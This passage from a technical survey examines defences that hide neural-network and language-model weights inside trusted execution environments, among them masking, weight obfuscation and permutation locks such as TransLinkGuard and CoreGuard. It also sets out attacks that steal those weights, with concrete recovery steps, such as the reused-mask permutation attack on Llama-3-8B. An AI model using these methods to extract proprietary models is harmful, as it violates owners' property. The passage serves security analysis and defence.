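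Such networks are tiny, and larger ones remain difficult to extract. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) notes that the attacks typically need 64-bit arithmetic and small, simple networks, so they do not apply to its own convolutional models, which compute in 16 bits. Depth is also an obstacle. In *Extraction meets Distillation* (2026), Biswas, Ojha and colleagues gave their attack privileged access to gradients, hidden activations and the victim's parameters, but it still recovered no neurons from the deepest hidden layer of their largest synthetic ReLU network. With Leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative values instead of setting them to zero, it recovered 51 to 57 neurons.

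One reason may be that inactive neurons hide their outgoing weights. *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (2026) explains that if a neuron in the preceding layer outputs zero near the target neuron's switching point, the attacker cannot measure the weight connecting the two. The attacker then has to find other switching points of the target neuron and combine the partial signatures.

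Partitioning a model makes some of this easier for an attacker. The TEE may hide only one or two layers, and the attacker can choose the activations that go in and read the raw numbers that come out. Low-precision arithmetic still makes exact recovery harder, but a thief who wants a working product can accept small errors.

### Extracting a block of a language model

The closest experiment to attacking a language-model layer in a TEE comes from Shi and Fu (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation*. Many language models contain feed-forward blocks of the form

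y = W₃(σ(W₁x) ⊙ W₂x)

where σ is a smooth relative of ReLU and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Shi and Fu could give a block any input and read its output, which is also what a TEE would allow if it ran the block and returned plain results.

Because σ is smooth, there are no sharp switching points to find. Shi and Fu instead shifted each input slightly in several directions and measured how the output curved, which gave them the directions of the rows of W₁. They then compared the outputs for x and −x. Half the difference between the two does not depend on the signs of these rows, so they used it to fit the sizes of the rows and the other two matrices. They found the signs last, using half the sum, which depends on them linearly.

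Shi and Fu tried this on six blocks from Qwen3-0.6B, using all 1,024 inputs and 128 of the 1,024 outputs. In 64-bit arithmetic, the copies' typical error was below 0.001%. Four tests with less precise arithmetic, on blocks from different models, gave typical errors between 0.3% and 4.6%, and none reproduced every stored weight. They did not test whether a language model still works well when such a copy replaces the original block.

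Three of the Qwen blocks took about 28.5 million queries each. Liu and colleagues fitted a formula to the speed of the TEE on a Raspberry Pi 3, which gives about a quarter of a second per query to a full block. At that rate the whole attack would last nearly three months, or about eight days on a device ten times as fast. These estimates are very rough because the formula was fitted to much smaller layers. A thief would probably do better to record ordinary activations and train a replacement.

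### What output scores reveal about the last layer

The last layer of a language model multiplies an activation h by a matrix U to get a score for every word in the vocabulary. In 2024 Carlini and colleagues showed that an attacker can recover U, up to a symmetry, from the outputs of a model's public interface. Shi and Fu mention that this was possible because the interface returned the log probabilities of the most likely words and let users raise or lower a word's score.

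The attack relies on the vocabulary being much larger than the activation. A model might have 100,000 words but only 4,096 entries in h. However many sets of scores the attacker collects, all of them are combinations of the same 4,096 columns of U. A standard factorisation finds how many columns there are, which reveals the width of the model, and the space that they span. It cannot find the columns themselves, because

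Uh = (UG)(G⁻¹h)

for any invertible matrix G. The attacker gets UG without knowing G.

If a split model exposes h, the input to its last layer, even this protection disappears, because the attacker can read both h and the scores, and the problem becomes the linear one above. The TEE should therefore choose the next word itself and keep the scores inside.

This result did not lead to the extraction of whole language models. Shi and Fu say that deriving an inner block's responses from the final output remains unsolved. Their attack needs direct access to the block, which a carelessly designed boundary would provide.

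### Letting nothing back out

A simple defence is to let data flow into the TEE but never back out, except for the final label. MirrorNet does this with two networks that run side by side. The larger one, the backbone, has the original model's architecture and runs in the normal world. The smaller one, the companion, has one to four channels per layer and runs in the TEE. After each layer, the device copies a few of the backbone's channels into the TEE, where the companion combines them with its own results. At the end, the TEE adds the two networks' scores and returns the label.

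The owner trains both networks together from random weights, so the backbone learns to rely on the companion and performs worse without it. The table gives results on CIFAR10 for three image classifiers of increasing depth, each with four companion channels. The last column compares the protected model with the original network running unprotected on the same board.

| Network | Both parts together | Exposed backbone alone | Gap in points | Added time |
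|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-7 | 91.9% | 73.3% | 18.6 | 0.99% |
| VGG-11 | 92.3% | 79.7% | 12.6 | 0.72% |
| VGG-16 | 94.7% | 86.1% | 8.6 | 0.48% |

The extra time is very small, but the protection weakens as the network gets better. With VGG-16, the thief gets an 86% accurate classifier without any training. Using one companion channel instead of four shrinks the gap for that network to 0.2 points.

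Liu and colleagues argue that an attacker would have to retrain the backbone from scratch, but they do not report trying to fine-tune it. Their LeNet-5 experiment suggests that fine-tuning could take little effort. With one-way flow, the attacker can also still see everything that enters the companion and the resulting labels, and could use them to train their own companion. Li and colleagues list the backbone's leakage as MirrorNet's main limitation.

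A year later, the same lead author revised the idea in *TBNet* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024). *TBNet* starts with two full-size branches, one on each side of the boundary, and places the victim's weights in the exposed one. Joint training then moves part of what the victim has learned into the TEE branch. The owner repeatedly removes the 10% of channels that matter least to the two branches combined and retrains what is left, until accuracy falls too far. The owner then restores the exposed branch to its state before the last removal, so its structure no longer matches the hidden branch's.

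On CIFAR100, a protected VGG18 reached 68.37% accuracy, while its exposed branch reached 42.64%. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the exposed branch on the entire training set, its accuracy rose to 65.59%. This test does not show how much the exposed weights helped, because an attacker with that much data could train a decent network from scratch. Comparing the fine-tuned branch with a new network trained on the same data would show the difference.

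TBNet also saves much less work than MirrorNet. It ran at most 1.22 times as fast as the whole victim model inside the TEE and used up to 2.45 times less secure memory. The exposed branch adds little accuracy. On CIFAR10, the TEE branch of VGG18 reached 87.57% when retrained alone, compared with 90.72% for the two branches together. An owner who can accept a loss of about three points could run a smaller model entirely in the TEE, without exposing any of it.

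### Masking what goes out

Designs that need results back from the accelerator cannot use one-way flow, but they can mask the activations. This method comes from Tramèr and Boneh's Slalom system.

Before the input arrives, the TEE draws a random mask r and computes rW. It later sends x + r to the accelerator, which multiplies this by W. The TEE then subtracts the effect of the mask:

(x + r)W − rW = xW

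This hides x only if the arithmetic wraps around, as on a clock. Suppose the layer is g(x) = 3x, the input is 7, the mask is 98 and the modulus is 101, so numbers return to 0 after 100.

| Step | Where | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare the mask's effect | TEE | 3 × 98 = 294 | 92 |
| Mask the input | TEE | 7 + 98 = 105 | 4 |
| Compute the layer | Accelerator | 3 × 4 | 12 |
| Remove the mask's effect | TEE | 12 − 92 = −80 | 21 |

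The attacker sees only 4 and 12. For every possible input from 0 to 100, exactly one mask would have produced 4, and all masks are equally likely, so the attacker learns nothing about the input from the 4. The 12 adds nothing, because anyone who knows the layer can compute it from the 4. With fresh masks at every crossing, the attacker has no input-output pairs to use in solving for a hidden layer. The TEE must never use a mask twice. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* describes attacks on systems that build their masks from a small reused set.

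The modulus must be larger than the range of possible outputs. With an input of 40, the TEE would recover 19 instead of the correct answer, 120. Neural networks also use fractions and negative numbers, so Slalom multiplies weights and inputs by 256 and rounds them to whole numbers. Its modulus is 2²⁴ − 3, or about 16.8 million. The product of two scaled numbers is 65,536 times too large, so this modulus leaves room for true outputs spanning about 256 units. That was enough for the image classifiers Tramèr and Boneh tested, whose accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point.

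Wider layers may need a larger modulus. If weights and activations are whole numbers between −127 and 127, a sum of 4,096 products can reach 66 million in either direction. Real sums rarely come close to this limit because positive and negative terms cancel, but an owner has to check that the modulus is large enough.

Masking has two other drawbacks. First, it works only for linear layers, because the TEE cannot remove a mask after a step such as ReLU. Data must therefore cross the boundary around every layer, which came to over 50 MB per image for VGG16. Second, computing rW takes as much work as the layer itself, so the TEE has to do it in advance or, as Li and colleagues note, receive the results from the owner's server.

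### Checking the accelerator's answer

A mask does not stop the accelerator from returning a wrong answer. If it returns 13 instead of 12 in the example, the TEE gets 22 instead of 21. An attacker can therefore shift a hidden activation by any chosen amount without reading it, then watch how the model's output changes. Li and colleagues warn that repeating this could gradually reveal what the TEE is protecting.

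Slalom catches such changes with a test that Freivalds published in 1977. The TEE picks a secret random vector s and computes Ws once, in advance. When the accelerator claims that xW = y, the TEE compares two single numbers:

y · s and x · (Ws)

If the answer is correct, they always match. In the earlier two-by-two example, W has the rows (2, 1) and (−1, 3). Let s be (2, 5), so that Ws is (9, 13). For the input (3, 1), the correct output (5, 6) gives 5 × 2 + 6 × 5 = 40, and the other side gives 3 × 9 + 1 × 13 = 40. A false output of (5, 7) would give 45, and the TEE would stop. The false output (10, 4) would pass, but an attacker who does not know s could find such an output only by luck.

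The check takes one multiplication for each input and each output. For a layer with 4,096 of both, that is 8,192 multiplications instead of 16.8 million. If the TEE draws each entry of s from n possible values, the chance of missing an error is at most 1/n. Slalom draws from about a million values and checks every layer twice, so an attacker has less than one chance in 22 billion of getting an error past the checks in a 50-layer network.

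With both masking and checking, VGG16 ran 10.7 times as fast as it did entirely inside the enclave, not counting the time to prepare the masks. Checking alone gave a speed-up of up to 20.3 times, partly because the enclave no longer had to hold the full weights.

These measures protect the input and the correctness of the result. The accelerator still holds the matrix W in plain form, so Zhang and colleagues list Slalom among the designs that cannot prevent model stealing. TEESlice can use the same masks safely because its exposed weights were already public. An owner whose exposed weights are private has to disguise them as well.

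## Disguising the weights that the accelerator sees

With weight obfuscation, the accelerator multiplies the input X by a disguised version of W, and the TEE uses a secret key to recover XW.

### Why a random mask is too expensive

Zhou and colleagues set two conditions for such a disguise, apart from security. The TEE must recover exactly XW, and

cost of disguising + cost of recovering ≪ cost of computing XW

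Otherwise the TEE might as well do the multiplication itself.

The most obvious disguise, adding a different random number to every weight, hides the weights well but saves the TEE no multiplications. If the weights are W and the random numbers are R, the accelerator holds W + R. For an input X it returns XW + XR, and the TEE has to subtract XR. R has as many entries as W, so for one token and a layer 4,096 wide, computing XR takes the same 16.8 million multiplications as computing XW.

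Slalom's TEE can compute its corrections in advance because they depend only on the mask and the weights. When the mask R is applied to the weights instead, the correction XR depends on the input X, which arrives only when inference begins. R therefore needs some structure that makes XR quick to compute, and an attacker may be able to exploit that structure. *SLIM*, by Wang, Guan and colleagues, describes existing schemes for language models as either secure but slow, because they call the TEE so often, or fast but insecure.

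### Four cheap operations

Zhou and colleagues found that seven published schemes disguise weights with only four operations. The table shows the arithmetic needed to undo each operation for a single token and a layer 4,096 wide.

| Operation | What the accelerator holds | How the TEE recovers XW | Multiplications or divisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reordering columns | WΠ | Puts the outputs back in order | None |
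| Scaling columns | WD | Divides each output by its secret factor | 4,096 |
| Sparse mask (here on 1% of the weights) | W + S | Subtracts XS | About 168,000 |
| Low-rank mask (here of rank 2) | W + AB | Subtracts (XA)B | 16,384 |

Π is a matrix that shuffles columns, and D holds one scaling factor per column. Almost all entries of S are zero. A is tall and thin and B is short and wide, as in a LoRA adapter, so their product changes every weight but takes little compute to apply.

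For example, suppose W has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4). Scaling its columns by 2 and 5 gives (2, 10) and (6, 20), and swapping the columns gives (10, 2) and (20, 6), which the accelerator stores. For the input (1, 1), the accelerator returns (30, 8). The TEE swaps the two numbers back, divides them by 2 and 5, and gets (4, 6), which is the input multiplied by W.

The TEE adds a mask to the weights, then subtracts the mask's effect from the accelerator's output. If the TEE adds 7 to the top right entry of W, the accelerator returns (4, 13) for the same input, and the TEE subtracts 7 from the second number. For a low-rank mask, let A be the column (1, 2) and B the row (3, 1). The accelerator then holds W + AB, whose rows are (4, 3) and (9, 6), and returns (13, 9). The TEE multiplies the input by A to get 3, multiplies B by 3 to get (9, 3), and subtracts this from the accelerator's output.

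Recovery may take longer in practice than a count of multiplications suggests. Zhou and colleagues timed each operation on a layer 768 wide with 768 tokens. The multiplication took about 0.24 milliseconds on the GPU. Undoing the disguise took 0.87 milliseconds for scaling, 4.12 for reordering, 5.93 for a rank-2 mask and 7.43 for a sparse mask. Reordering involves no arithmetic, so most of its time is presumably spent moving data.

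The TEE side of this prototype ran in Python, and better code would probably be faster. The comparison also omits the time the TEE would need for the whole multiplication, and the efficiency condition depends on that time.

### How the published schemes use them

*ShadowNet* (2020) protects convolutional networks on phones, with a prototype built on TensorFlow Lite and OP-TEE, an operating system for TrustZone. It shuffles the filters of each layer and scales them by random factors. It also adds a dense mask to the weights, and avoids the overhead of removing it by handing part of the mask's computation to the GPU. Zhou and colleagues point out that sharing this computation gives the attacker extra information about the mask.

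SOTER uses the simplest disguise, multiplying all the weights of a layer by one secret number μ, which Shen and colleagues call a blinding coin. If μ is positive, ReLU preserves the scaling, because max(0, μx) = μ max(0, x). The GPU can therefore run several layers in a row before the TEE divides the result by the product of their coins.

Layers that stay in the TEE also need coins. Suppose a GPU layer has the coin 3 and returns 12. The TEE divides by 3, applies ReLU and sends 4 to the next GPU layer. An attacker who sees both numbers can divide 12 by 4 to recover the coin. If the TEE multiplies its result by another coin, say 5, the attacker sees 12 and 20 and learns only the ratio of the two coins.

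Shen and colleagues found that SOTER protects a model about as well as a full enclave. They tested this with an attack that trained copies of VGG19 and a translation transformer on synthetic examples, equal in number to 10% of the training set. But the attacker set all unknown weights to random starting values, apparently including the disguised ones, so the test mainly shows how little an attacker gains without using the weights on the GPU. SOTER multiplies the disguised weights in a layer by the same secret number, so an attacker can still see the ratio between any two of them. This falls well short of the "semantic security" that Shen and colleagues claim, under which the attacker learns nothing significant about the weights.

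NNSplitter uses a sparse mask to change about 0.002% of the weights, or some 336 in a layer of 16.8 million, so that the exposed model works badly. It keeps the original values in the TEE. *NNSplitter* (2023) tests whether an attacker could find the altered weights, or restore the model's accuracy by fine-tuning it on limited data. The method makes the altered weights harder to find by keeping their new values within the normal range and not simply choosing the weights with the largest gradients. A public checkpoint could still help an attacker find them, since an altered weight may be unusually far from its public value.

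The Magnitude scheme, which hides the largest 1% of weights, also amounts to a sparse mask, because removing a weight has the same effect as adding its negative to it.

TSQP is a scaling scheme for quantised models, which store each weight as a small whole number and share a scale factor among many weights. For instance, a weight of 0.6 might be stored as 30, with a scale of 0.02. According to Zhou and colleagues, the accelerator holds the whole numbers while the TEE applies the scale. TSQP also trains the model to be "dissimilar", presumably so that its weights look less like the public checkpoint's.

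Four of TSQP's five designers went on to develop LoRO. In *LoRO*, Xiong, Sun and colleagues (2025) identify a statistical weakness in earlier schemes and exploit it with an attack called Model Stealing Attack with Prior. They counter the attack with a low-rank mask that changes every weight. They report no loss of accuracy and an average latency of 1.49×, compared with 112× when the TEE runs everything. However, the mask has little randomness, since at rank 4 it uses only 32,768 secret numbers to hide 16.8 million weights.

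### Mixing columns together

Scaling and reordering leave each column of W recognisable as a longer or shorter copy of the original in a different place. GroupCover, a scheme from 2024, instead mixes groups of weight vectors. For the same example matrix, the TEE could replace the columns (1, 3) and (2, 4) with their sum, (3, 7), and the first plus twice the second, (5, 11). The input (1, 1) then gives (10, 16). The TEE subtracts 10 from 16 to get the true second output, 6, and subtracts that from 10 to get the true first output, 4.

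Mixing columns in larger groups hides more about the weights but takes longer to undo. With groups of *g* columns, the TEE needs about *g* multiplications per output to undo the mixing, so if all 4,096 columns were mixed, this would take as much work as computing XW.

According to Zhou and colleagues, GroupCover forms its groups from the distances between weight vectors. Fine-tuning usually changes these distances only a little, so an attacker could calculate them from the public checkpoint and guess which vectors are grouped together.

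Zhou and colleagues' own defence mixes columns in pairs and also mixes the rows. To do this, the TEE multiplies the input by a sparse matrix M and the weights by its inverse, and the two cancel:

(XM)(M⁻¹W) = XW

Undoing the column mixing took 11.61 milliseconds in their prototype, longer than any of the four older operations they timed.

### Hiding real weights among fake ones

*MazeNet* (Shanker, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) leaves the real weights unchanged and surrounds them with fake ones to guard against theft by a cloud company. The method cuts a network into pieces and runs some of them in enclaves. It adds synthetic neurons to each of the other pieces, with weights drawn from a distribution like that of the real layer, and shuffles them in among the real neurons. It then adds whole synthetic layers. The ordinary processor computes everything in these pieces, including the non-linear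 steps, and the enclave discards the fake outputs from the results it receives.

Data therefore crosses the boundary only between pieces of the network, which can reduce transfers by up to 90%. However, MazeNet increased computation fivefold for VGG16 and eightfold for ResNet50. VGG16 still handled up to 30 times as many images per second as it did inside an enclave, and its response time fell from 3 seconds to 0.6 seconds. ResNet50 and DenseNet201 did not respond faster. MazeNet also had more hardware than the baseline, using a 36-core server and three enclave machines, while the baseline used one desktop processor.

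The security argument is a count. If a piece has N outputs, a thief who guesses which are real has a chance of

1 / (2ᴺ − 1)

or about one in a million for 20 outputs. Shanker and colleagues did not run an attack. The count assumes that every combination looks equally likely, which would not hold for a thief who has the public checkpoint and can see which filters resemble it. They assume that the cloud company doesn't know the network's architecture, while the standard attacker on a device can usually identify it.

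The thief may not need to guess. They could keep the entire piece, including the fakes, and train a replacement for the next enclave layer on all N outputs. Training would tend to give the useless outputs little weight.

*MirageNet* (2026) rebuilds each convolutional layer from a shared set of base kernels, adds fake kernels as decoys and shuffles the channels. The TEE keeps the coefficients and the shuffling keys.

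### Combining the operations

If each operation hides something different, a designer might hope to build a strong disguise by applying many of them in turn. Zhou and colleagues proved that any efficient combination of the four cheap operations can be written as

(W + S + L)DΠ

with one sparse mask S, one low-rank mask L, one scaling D and one reordering Π.

The proof tidies up the sequence with a few rules:

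- Two scalings in a row make one scaling, and two reorderings make one reordering.
- Reordering and then scaling is the same as scaling first, with the factors rearranged, and then reordering. In the example, swapping the columns and then scaling by 2 and 5 gives the same matrix as scaling by 5 and 2 and then swapping.
- Scaling or reordering a masked matrix leaves the mask sparse or low-rank.
- Two low-rank masks add up to another, whose rank is at most the sum of theirs. Two sparse masks add up to a sparse mask in the same way.

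Applying these rules moves all the masks to one side and merges the rest, which gives WDΠ + L′ + S′. Multiplying each mask by the inverse of DΠ then lets DΠ be factored out, leaving the masks in the bracket with W, and both masks keep their structure. The number of steps has to stay small because ranks add up, and a mask with a high enough rank takes a lot of computation to remove.

Repeating the shuffling, scaling and masking therefore only changes the key. Six of the seven schemes that Zhou and colleagues compared use only one of the four operations. The exception, ArrowCloak from *Game of Arrows* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025), uses a low-rank mask, scaling and reordering.

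The theorem shows that the combined disguise includes all the others it covers as special cases, but not whether the combined disguise is secure. It doesn't cover GroupCover's mixing, MazeNet's fake layers or ShadowNet's dense mask.

### Disguised weights with readable activations

None of the four operations hides the input. In Zhou and colleagues' setting, the accelerator sees X in plain form. The TEE recovers XW, applies the non-linear step f and releases the result as the next layer's input. An attacker can record both X and f(XW), and solve for W as if it had not been disguised. *Amulet* (2025) gives this as the reason for disguising the non-linear layers too. It uses separate methods for them because matrix tricks do not work on non-linear layers.

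The other remedy is to mask the inputs. ShadowNet adds a one-time pad to each input, and the TEE subtracts the pad's effect from the result before undoing the scaling. Preparing the pads again adds work. According to *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*, designers therefore store a small fixed set of masks with their effects and combine these at random during inference.

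### Fixed and refreshed keys

NNSplitter, TSQP and TransLinkGuard (which shuffles a transformer's weights) each disguise the weights once and keep the same key, so the only extra work during inference is recovery. But an attacker can keep collecting data about that one disguise for as long as they have the device.

SOTER, LoRO and ArrowCloak change their keys, and each time the TEE has to build a new disguised copy of every matrix from the true weights and send it to the accelerator. For Zhou and colleagues' 768-wide layer, building the copy took 0.82 milliseconds for scaling, about 1 for either mask and 3.96 for reordering. If the time grows in proportion to the number of weights, one refresh of Llama-3-8B would take roughly 11 seconds for scaling or 54 for reordering, not counting the time to move several gigabytes to the accelerator. Shen and colleagues reduce the delay by preparing new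 copies when the processor is idle. They also replace a coin only after n² inferences, or about 16.8 million for a matrix 4,096 wide.

A new coin does little to protect SOTER's weights anyway, because the new matrix is just a multiple of the old one. With masks, refreshing can even help the attacker. A one-time pad hides a different activation each time, but every refreshed copy of a layer hides the same W. If an attacker records two copies with different low-rank masks, then

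(W + L₁) − (W + L₂) = L₁ − L₂

The weights cancel, leaving the attacker with a matrix that contains only the masks. Zhou and colleagues conclude that changing these keys more often can make the weights easier to recover.

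## Locking a transformer with secret permutations

A TEE that shuffles a layer's columns has to put the outputs back in order after every multiplication. This takes almost no arithmetic but many data transfers. Li, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *CoreGuard*, calculate that ShadowNet would need 448 transfers between the TEE and the GPU for each token from Llama-3-8B. Transformers allow an arrangement with fewer transfers, in which the accelerator does most of the reordering.

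### How the lock works

Suppose W has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4). For the input (5, 1), the layer computes 5 × (1, 2) + 1 × (3, 4) = (8, 14). If the owner swaps the two rows before shipping the matrix, the same input gives (16, 22), which is wrong. Swapping the input entries as well, to (1, 5), gives (8, 14) again. The swapped matrix therefore works only for someone who knows the matching order of the inputs.

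If π is the matrix that shuffles the entries of x, and πᵀ shuffles the rows of W to match, then

(xπ)(πᵀW) = xW

An activation with 4,096 entries has 4,096! possible orders, a number with about 13,000 digits, and the TEE can store any one of them in about 6 kilobytes. Nobody could guess the right order, as the locks' designers point out, but an attacker who can find the entries' positions one at a time needs only a few thousand steps.

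### One layer of TransLinkGuard

*TransLinkGuard* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2024) gives every layer of the transformer its own secret order. In the table, π₁ is the order for the current layer and π₂ the order for the next. The activation inside the feed-forward block is usually wider than the others, so it has its own order, ρ. W is the second matrix of that block.

| Step | Where | Result |
|---|---|---|
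| Compute attention's queries, keys and values from xπ₁ | GPU | Normal order, because the shuffles cancel |
| Run attention and apply its output matrix, whose columns the owner has shuffled | GPU | oπ₁ |
| Add the layer's input (the residual connection) | GPU | xπ₁ + oπ₁ = hπ₁ |
| Apply the first part of the feed-forward block | GPU | a, in normal order |
| Add a mask m and shuffle | TEE | (a + m)ρ |
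| Multiply by ρᵀW | GPU | aW + mW |
| Remove mW, add h and shuffle | TEE | (aW + h)π₂ |

The residual connection adds two activations entry by entry, so the owner shuffles the columns of attention's output matrix to put both in the same order. Normalisation still works on shuffled activations because the average and spread of a list of numbers do not depend on their order. The owner only has to shuffle the normalisation weights to match.

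The GPU cannot compute (a + m)ρ itself without learning ρ. If the TEE returned a shuffled copy of a without a mask, the attacker could compare it with a and recover the order. If it returned a + m without shuffling, the attacker could subtract a and learn the mask. Using both hides the permutation and the mask, provided the attacker cannot predict the mask.

### One visit instead of one per layer

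CoreGuard, from the same lead author, uses a single secret order π for every locked layer. The owner shuffles the columns of each layer's output matrices so that the layer's output is already in the order the next layer needs. Once an activation is in order π, it stays in that order without further help from the TEE.

The TEE therefore intervenes at one point per inference. It masks an activation, waits while the GPU multiplies it, then removes the mask and shuffles the result. This takes five transfers. TransLinkGuard repeats the procedure in 31 of Llama-3-8B's 32 layers, which takes 155 transfers.

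Li and colleagues place this point halfway through the network. The layers before it are in normal order and the layers after it are in the order π, so each half works internally but the two halves do not work together. If the TEE's step were near either end, a thief would have to replace only a layer or so. In their tests, stolen copies were most accurate when the step was near the beginning or end.

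CoreGuard is also designed to stop a different kind of thief. A competitor may want to take a base model that a company trained on private financial or medical data and fine-tune it for a task of its own. Li and colleagues call this stealing the model's "foundational capabilities". The competitor probably has plenty of labelled data for that task, so the usual 1% limit on such data makes little sense.

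### What the designers' attacks found

Both teams copied the exposed weights, still shuffled, into a substitute model and fine-tuned it. The accuracies in the table are averages of their individual results.

| | TransLinkGuard | CoreGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 20 (5 models, 4 tasks each) | 16 (4 models, 4 tasks each) |
| Attacker's share of the training data | 1% | 100% |
| Copy of the unshielded model | 71.8% | 51.8% |
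| Copy of the locked model | 29.1% | 6.3% |
| Black-box copy | 28.7% | 5.4% |
| Relative accuracy | 1.01× | 1.17× |

These attackers closed only about 1% and 2% of the gap between the two baselines. In CoreGuard's tests, running the second half of the model inside the TEE gave almost the same result as locking it (1.18×), so fine-tuning apparently recovered nothing useful from the shuffled weights. TEESlice scored 9.59×, about the same as no protection, as expected when the thief wants the backbone itself.

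The baselines in both papers are weak, however, because the black-box attacker knew only the architecture and did not start from a public checkpoint. That assumption is reasonable for a company's own base model, but less so for TransLinkGuard's tests, which used models such as LLaMA2-7B whose original weights anyone can download. A public checkpoint can also help an attacker work out the secret order, as the next section explains.

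The attackers' similar scores on PubMedQA, a set of medical questions, are also poor evidence that the lock works, because both did worse than guessing. The questions have three possible answers, so guessing should be right about a third of the time. Black-box copies of CoreGuard's four models scored between 5% and 12%, and copies of the locked models scored between 6% and 12.5%. The copies presumably produced text that was not a valid answer.

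Individual results also varied around the averages. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, the copy of GPT-2 stolen from TransLinkGuard scored 47.81%, against 35.17% for the black-box copy, so that attacker closed 28% of the gap. On the same task with RoBERTa, the stolen copy scored about nine points lower than the black-box copy.

Li and colleagues also tried an attack designed for TransLinkGuard. The attack trained new versions of the second feed-forward matrix and the normalisation that follows it, while keeping the other exposed weights frozen. It beat the black-box copy in all six cases, but by at most about four points. In a similar test in the CoreGuard paper, the attacker trained a substitute for the secret order itself and did no better than the black-box copy.

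Neither lock made the model noticeably less accurate. TransLinkGuard changed no score by more than 0.02 points. CoreGuard's largest change was a drop of half a point for Llama-3-8B on PubMedQA. All the PubMedQA scores are multiples of half a point, so the drop probably came from a single question.

### Overhead on paper

TransLinkGuard's TEE performs 0.0115% as many arithmetic operations as LLaMA2-7B. CoreGuard's performs about 0.0002% as many as Llama-3-8B. Both figures are operation counts, and neither team measured the speed of a protected model on a real device.

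For one token with a 128-token context, Li and colleagues estimate that TransLinkGuard moves 636 MB between the TEE and the GPU, while CoreGuard moves 20.5 MB. At their figure of 1 GB per second for TrustZone, this would take about 0.64 and 0.02 seconds, respectively. These estimates assume the device reprocesses the entire context for every token. Ordinary systems store earlier attention results and process only the new token, which would cut the data TransLinkGuard moves to about 5 MB. The number of transfers would stay the same and might then matter more than the amount of data.

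Both operation counts also leave out calculating mW, the effect of the mask. The two papers assign this calculation to the model's owner or to the TEE at an earlier time. The omission is large for TransLinkGuard, because the matrices involved hold about 1.9 billion of Llama-3-8B's 8 billion weights.

### The cost of a fresh mask

Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026) measured how long inference takes when the TEE draws a fresh mask and computes mW each time, in *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*. They ran TransLinkGuard's protocol for Llama-3-8B in a real SGX enclave. The matrix W has 14,336 rows and 4,096 columns, so one mask takes 58.7 million multiplications. This took more than 70 milliseconds per layer, or over two seconds per token for 32 layers. With a 128-token prompt, the first word of the reply appeared after 187 seconds.

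The enclave code used a single processor thread, and a multithreaded version would presumably narrow the gap. But the TEE would still do nearly a quarter of the model's heavy arithmetic.

A practical shortcut is to prepare a small number K of masks, n₁ to n_K, and store each with its effect. For every activation, the TEE draws random coefficients α and combines the stored values:

m = α₁n₁ + … + α_K n_K

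mW = α₁(n₁W) + … + α_K(n_K W)

The second line is correct because the layer is linear. Storing ten masks cuts the calculation from 70 milliseconds per layer to 0.23, and the memory needed from 224 MB to 0.7 MB. The first word then appeared after 3.61 seconds.

### How reused masks reveal the order

The masks are all combinations of the same K vectors, although they look random and the TEE may never use exactly the same one twice. With K = 10, they vary in only ten independent directions, while an activation with 14,336 entries could vary in 14,336.

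In a small example, an activation has three entries and there is a single stored mask, (1, 2, 4). The secret order moves the last entry to the front. The attacker sends the TEE an activation of zeros. If the random coefficient is 3, the mask is (3, 6, 12) and the TEE returns (12, 3, 6). The attacker now knows that every shuffled mask is a multiple of (4, 1, 2).

They next send (1, 0, 0). Suppose the coefficient is 5, so that the TEE returns (20, 6, 10). The only way to write this as a multiple of (4, 1, 2) plus a single 1 is

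(20, 6, 10) = 5 × (4, 1, 2) + (0, 1, 0)

The first entry has therefore moved to second place. Sending (0, 1, 0) and then (0, 0, 1) reveals where the other two go.

With K stored masks, the attacker sends zeros slightly more than K times. The answers describe all the directions in which the shuffled masks can vary. If the columns of Q are perpendicular unit vectors along these directions, the attacker can build a filter

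C = I − QQᵀ

where I is the identity matrix. Multiplying any shuffled mask by C gives zero. The attacker then sends an activation with a 1 in one place and zeros elsewhere, and applies C to the answer. The mask disappears, and what remains matches one column of C. The number of that column is the position to which the TEE moved the 1.

An attacker who does not know K can find it by counting the answers that are independent of the earlier ones. The count rises with each new answer until it reaches K. In Saini, Jiang and Liu's tests, the attack always failed with fewer than K observations of the masks and always succeeded once there were K.

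Once the attacker knows ρ, they can unshuffle W. They find π₂ in the same way from the TEE's second step and use it to unlock the next layer's attention matrices and the first part of its feed-forward block. They then repeat the procedure for each layer in turn.

| Model | Width of the masked activation | Calls to the TEE | Minutes for one layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 14,336 | 14,346 | 6.2 |
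| Gemma 3 27B | 21,504 | 21,514 | 14.3 |
| Llama-3-70B | 28,672 | 28,682 | 25.4 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 53,248 | 53,258 | 100.7 |

At this rate, all 32 layers of Llama-3-8B would take a little over three hours. The rebuilt model scored 82.34% on a set of school mathematics problems, the same as the original. It ran at 240 tokens per second without the TEE, while the protected model ran at 18.

### What the attack assumes

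The attack works only if the TEE reuses a small stored set of masks. TransLinkGuard's paper does not describe such reuse, and Saini, Jiang and Liu call their target a "TLG-like system". They argue that the overhead of fresh masks pushes anyone who deploys the design towards stored ones. The attack is therefore strong evidence against reusing masks, but it does not break TransLinkGuard when the TEE uses each mask only once.

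They also ran the attacks on simulations of the protocols, so the times in the table don't show how quickly a phone's TEE would answer 14,346 calls. The attacker would need the TEE to accept that many artificial activations, which the "honest-but-curious" attacker assumed in many papers would not send. The attack needs no side channel or public checkpoint.

A TEE could refuse suspicious inputs such as all zeros, a defence that Saini, Jiang and Liu did not test. This would probably only delay the attacker, who sees every ordinary activation before and after masking. Slightly more than 14,336 independent pairs of these activations should provide enough equations to find the same order.

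The attack paper does not test CoreGuard. If an owner combined CoreGuard with stored masks, the same attack should work at CoreGuard's single masking point. It would also do more damage, because one secret permutation locks the whole second half of the model.

None of the teams behind TransLinkGuard, CoreGuard, SOTER or TSQP seems to have published a reply.

### The same flaw in SOTER's and TSQP's checks

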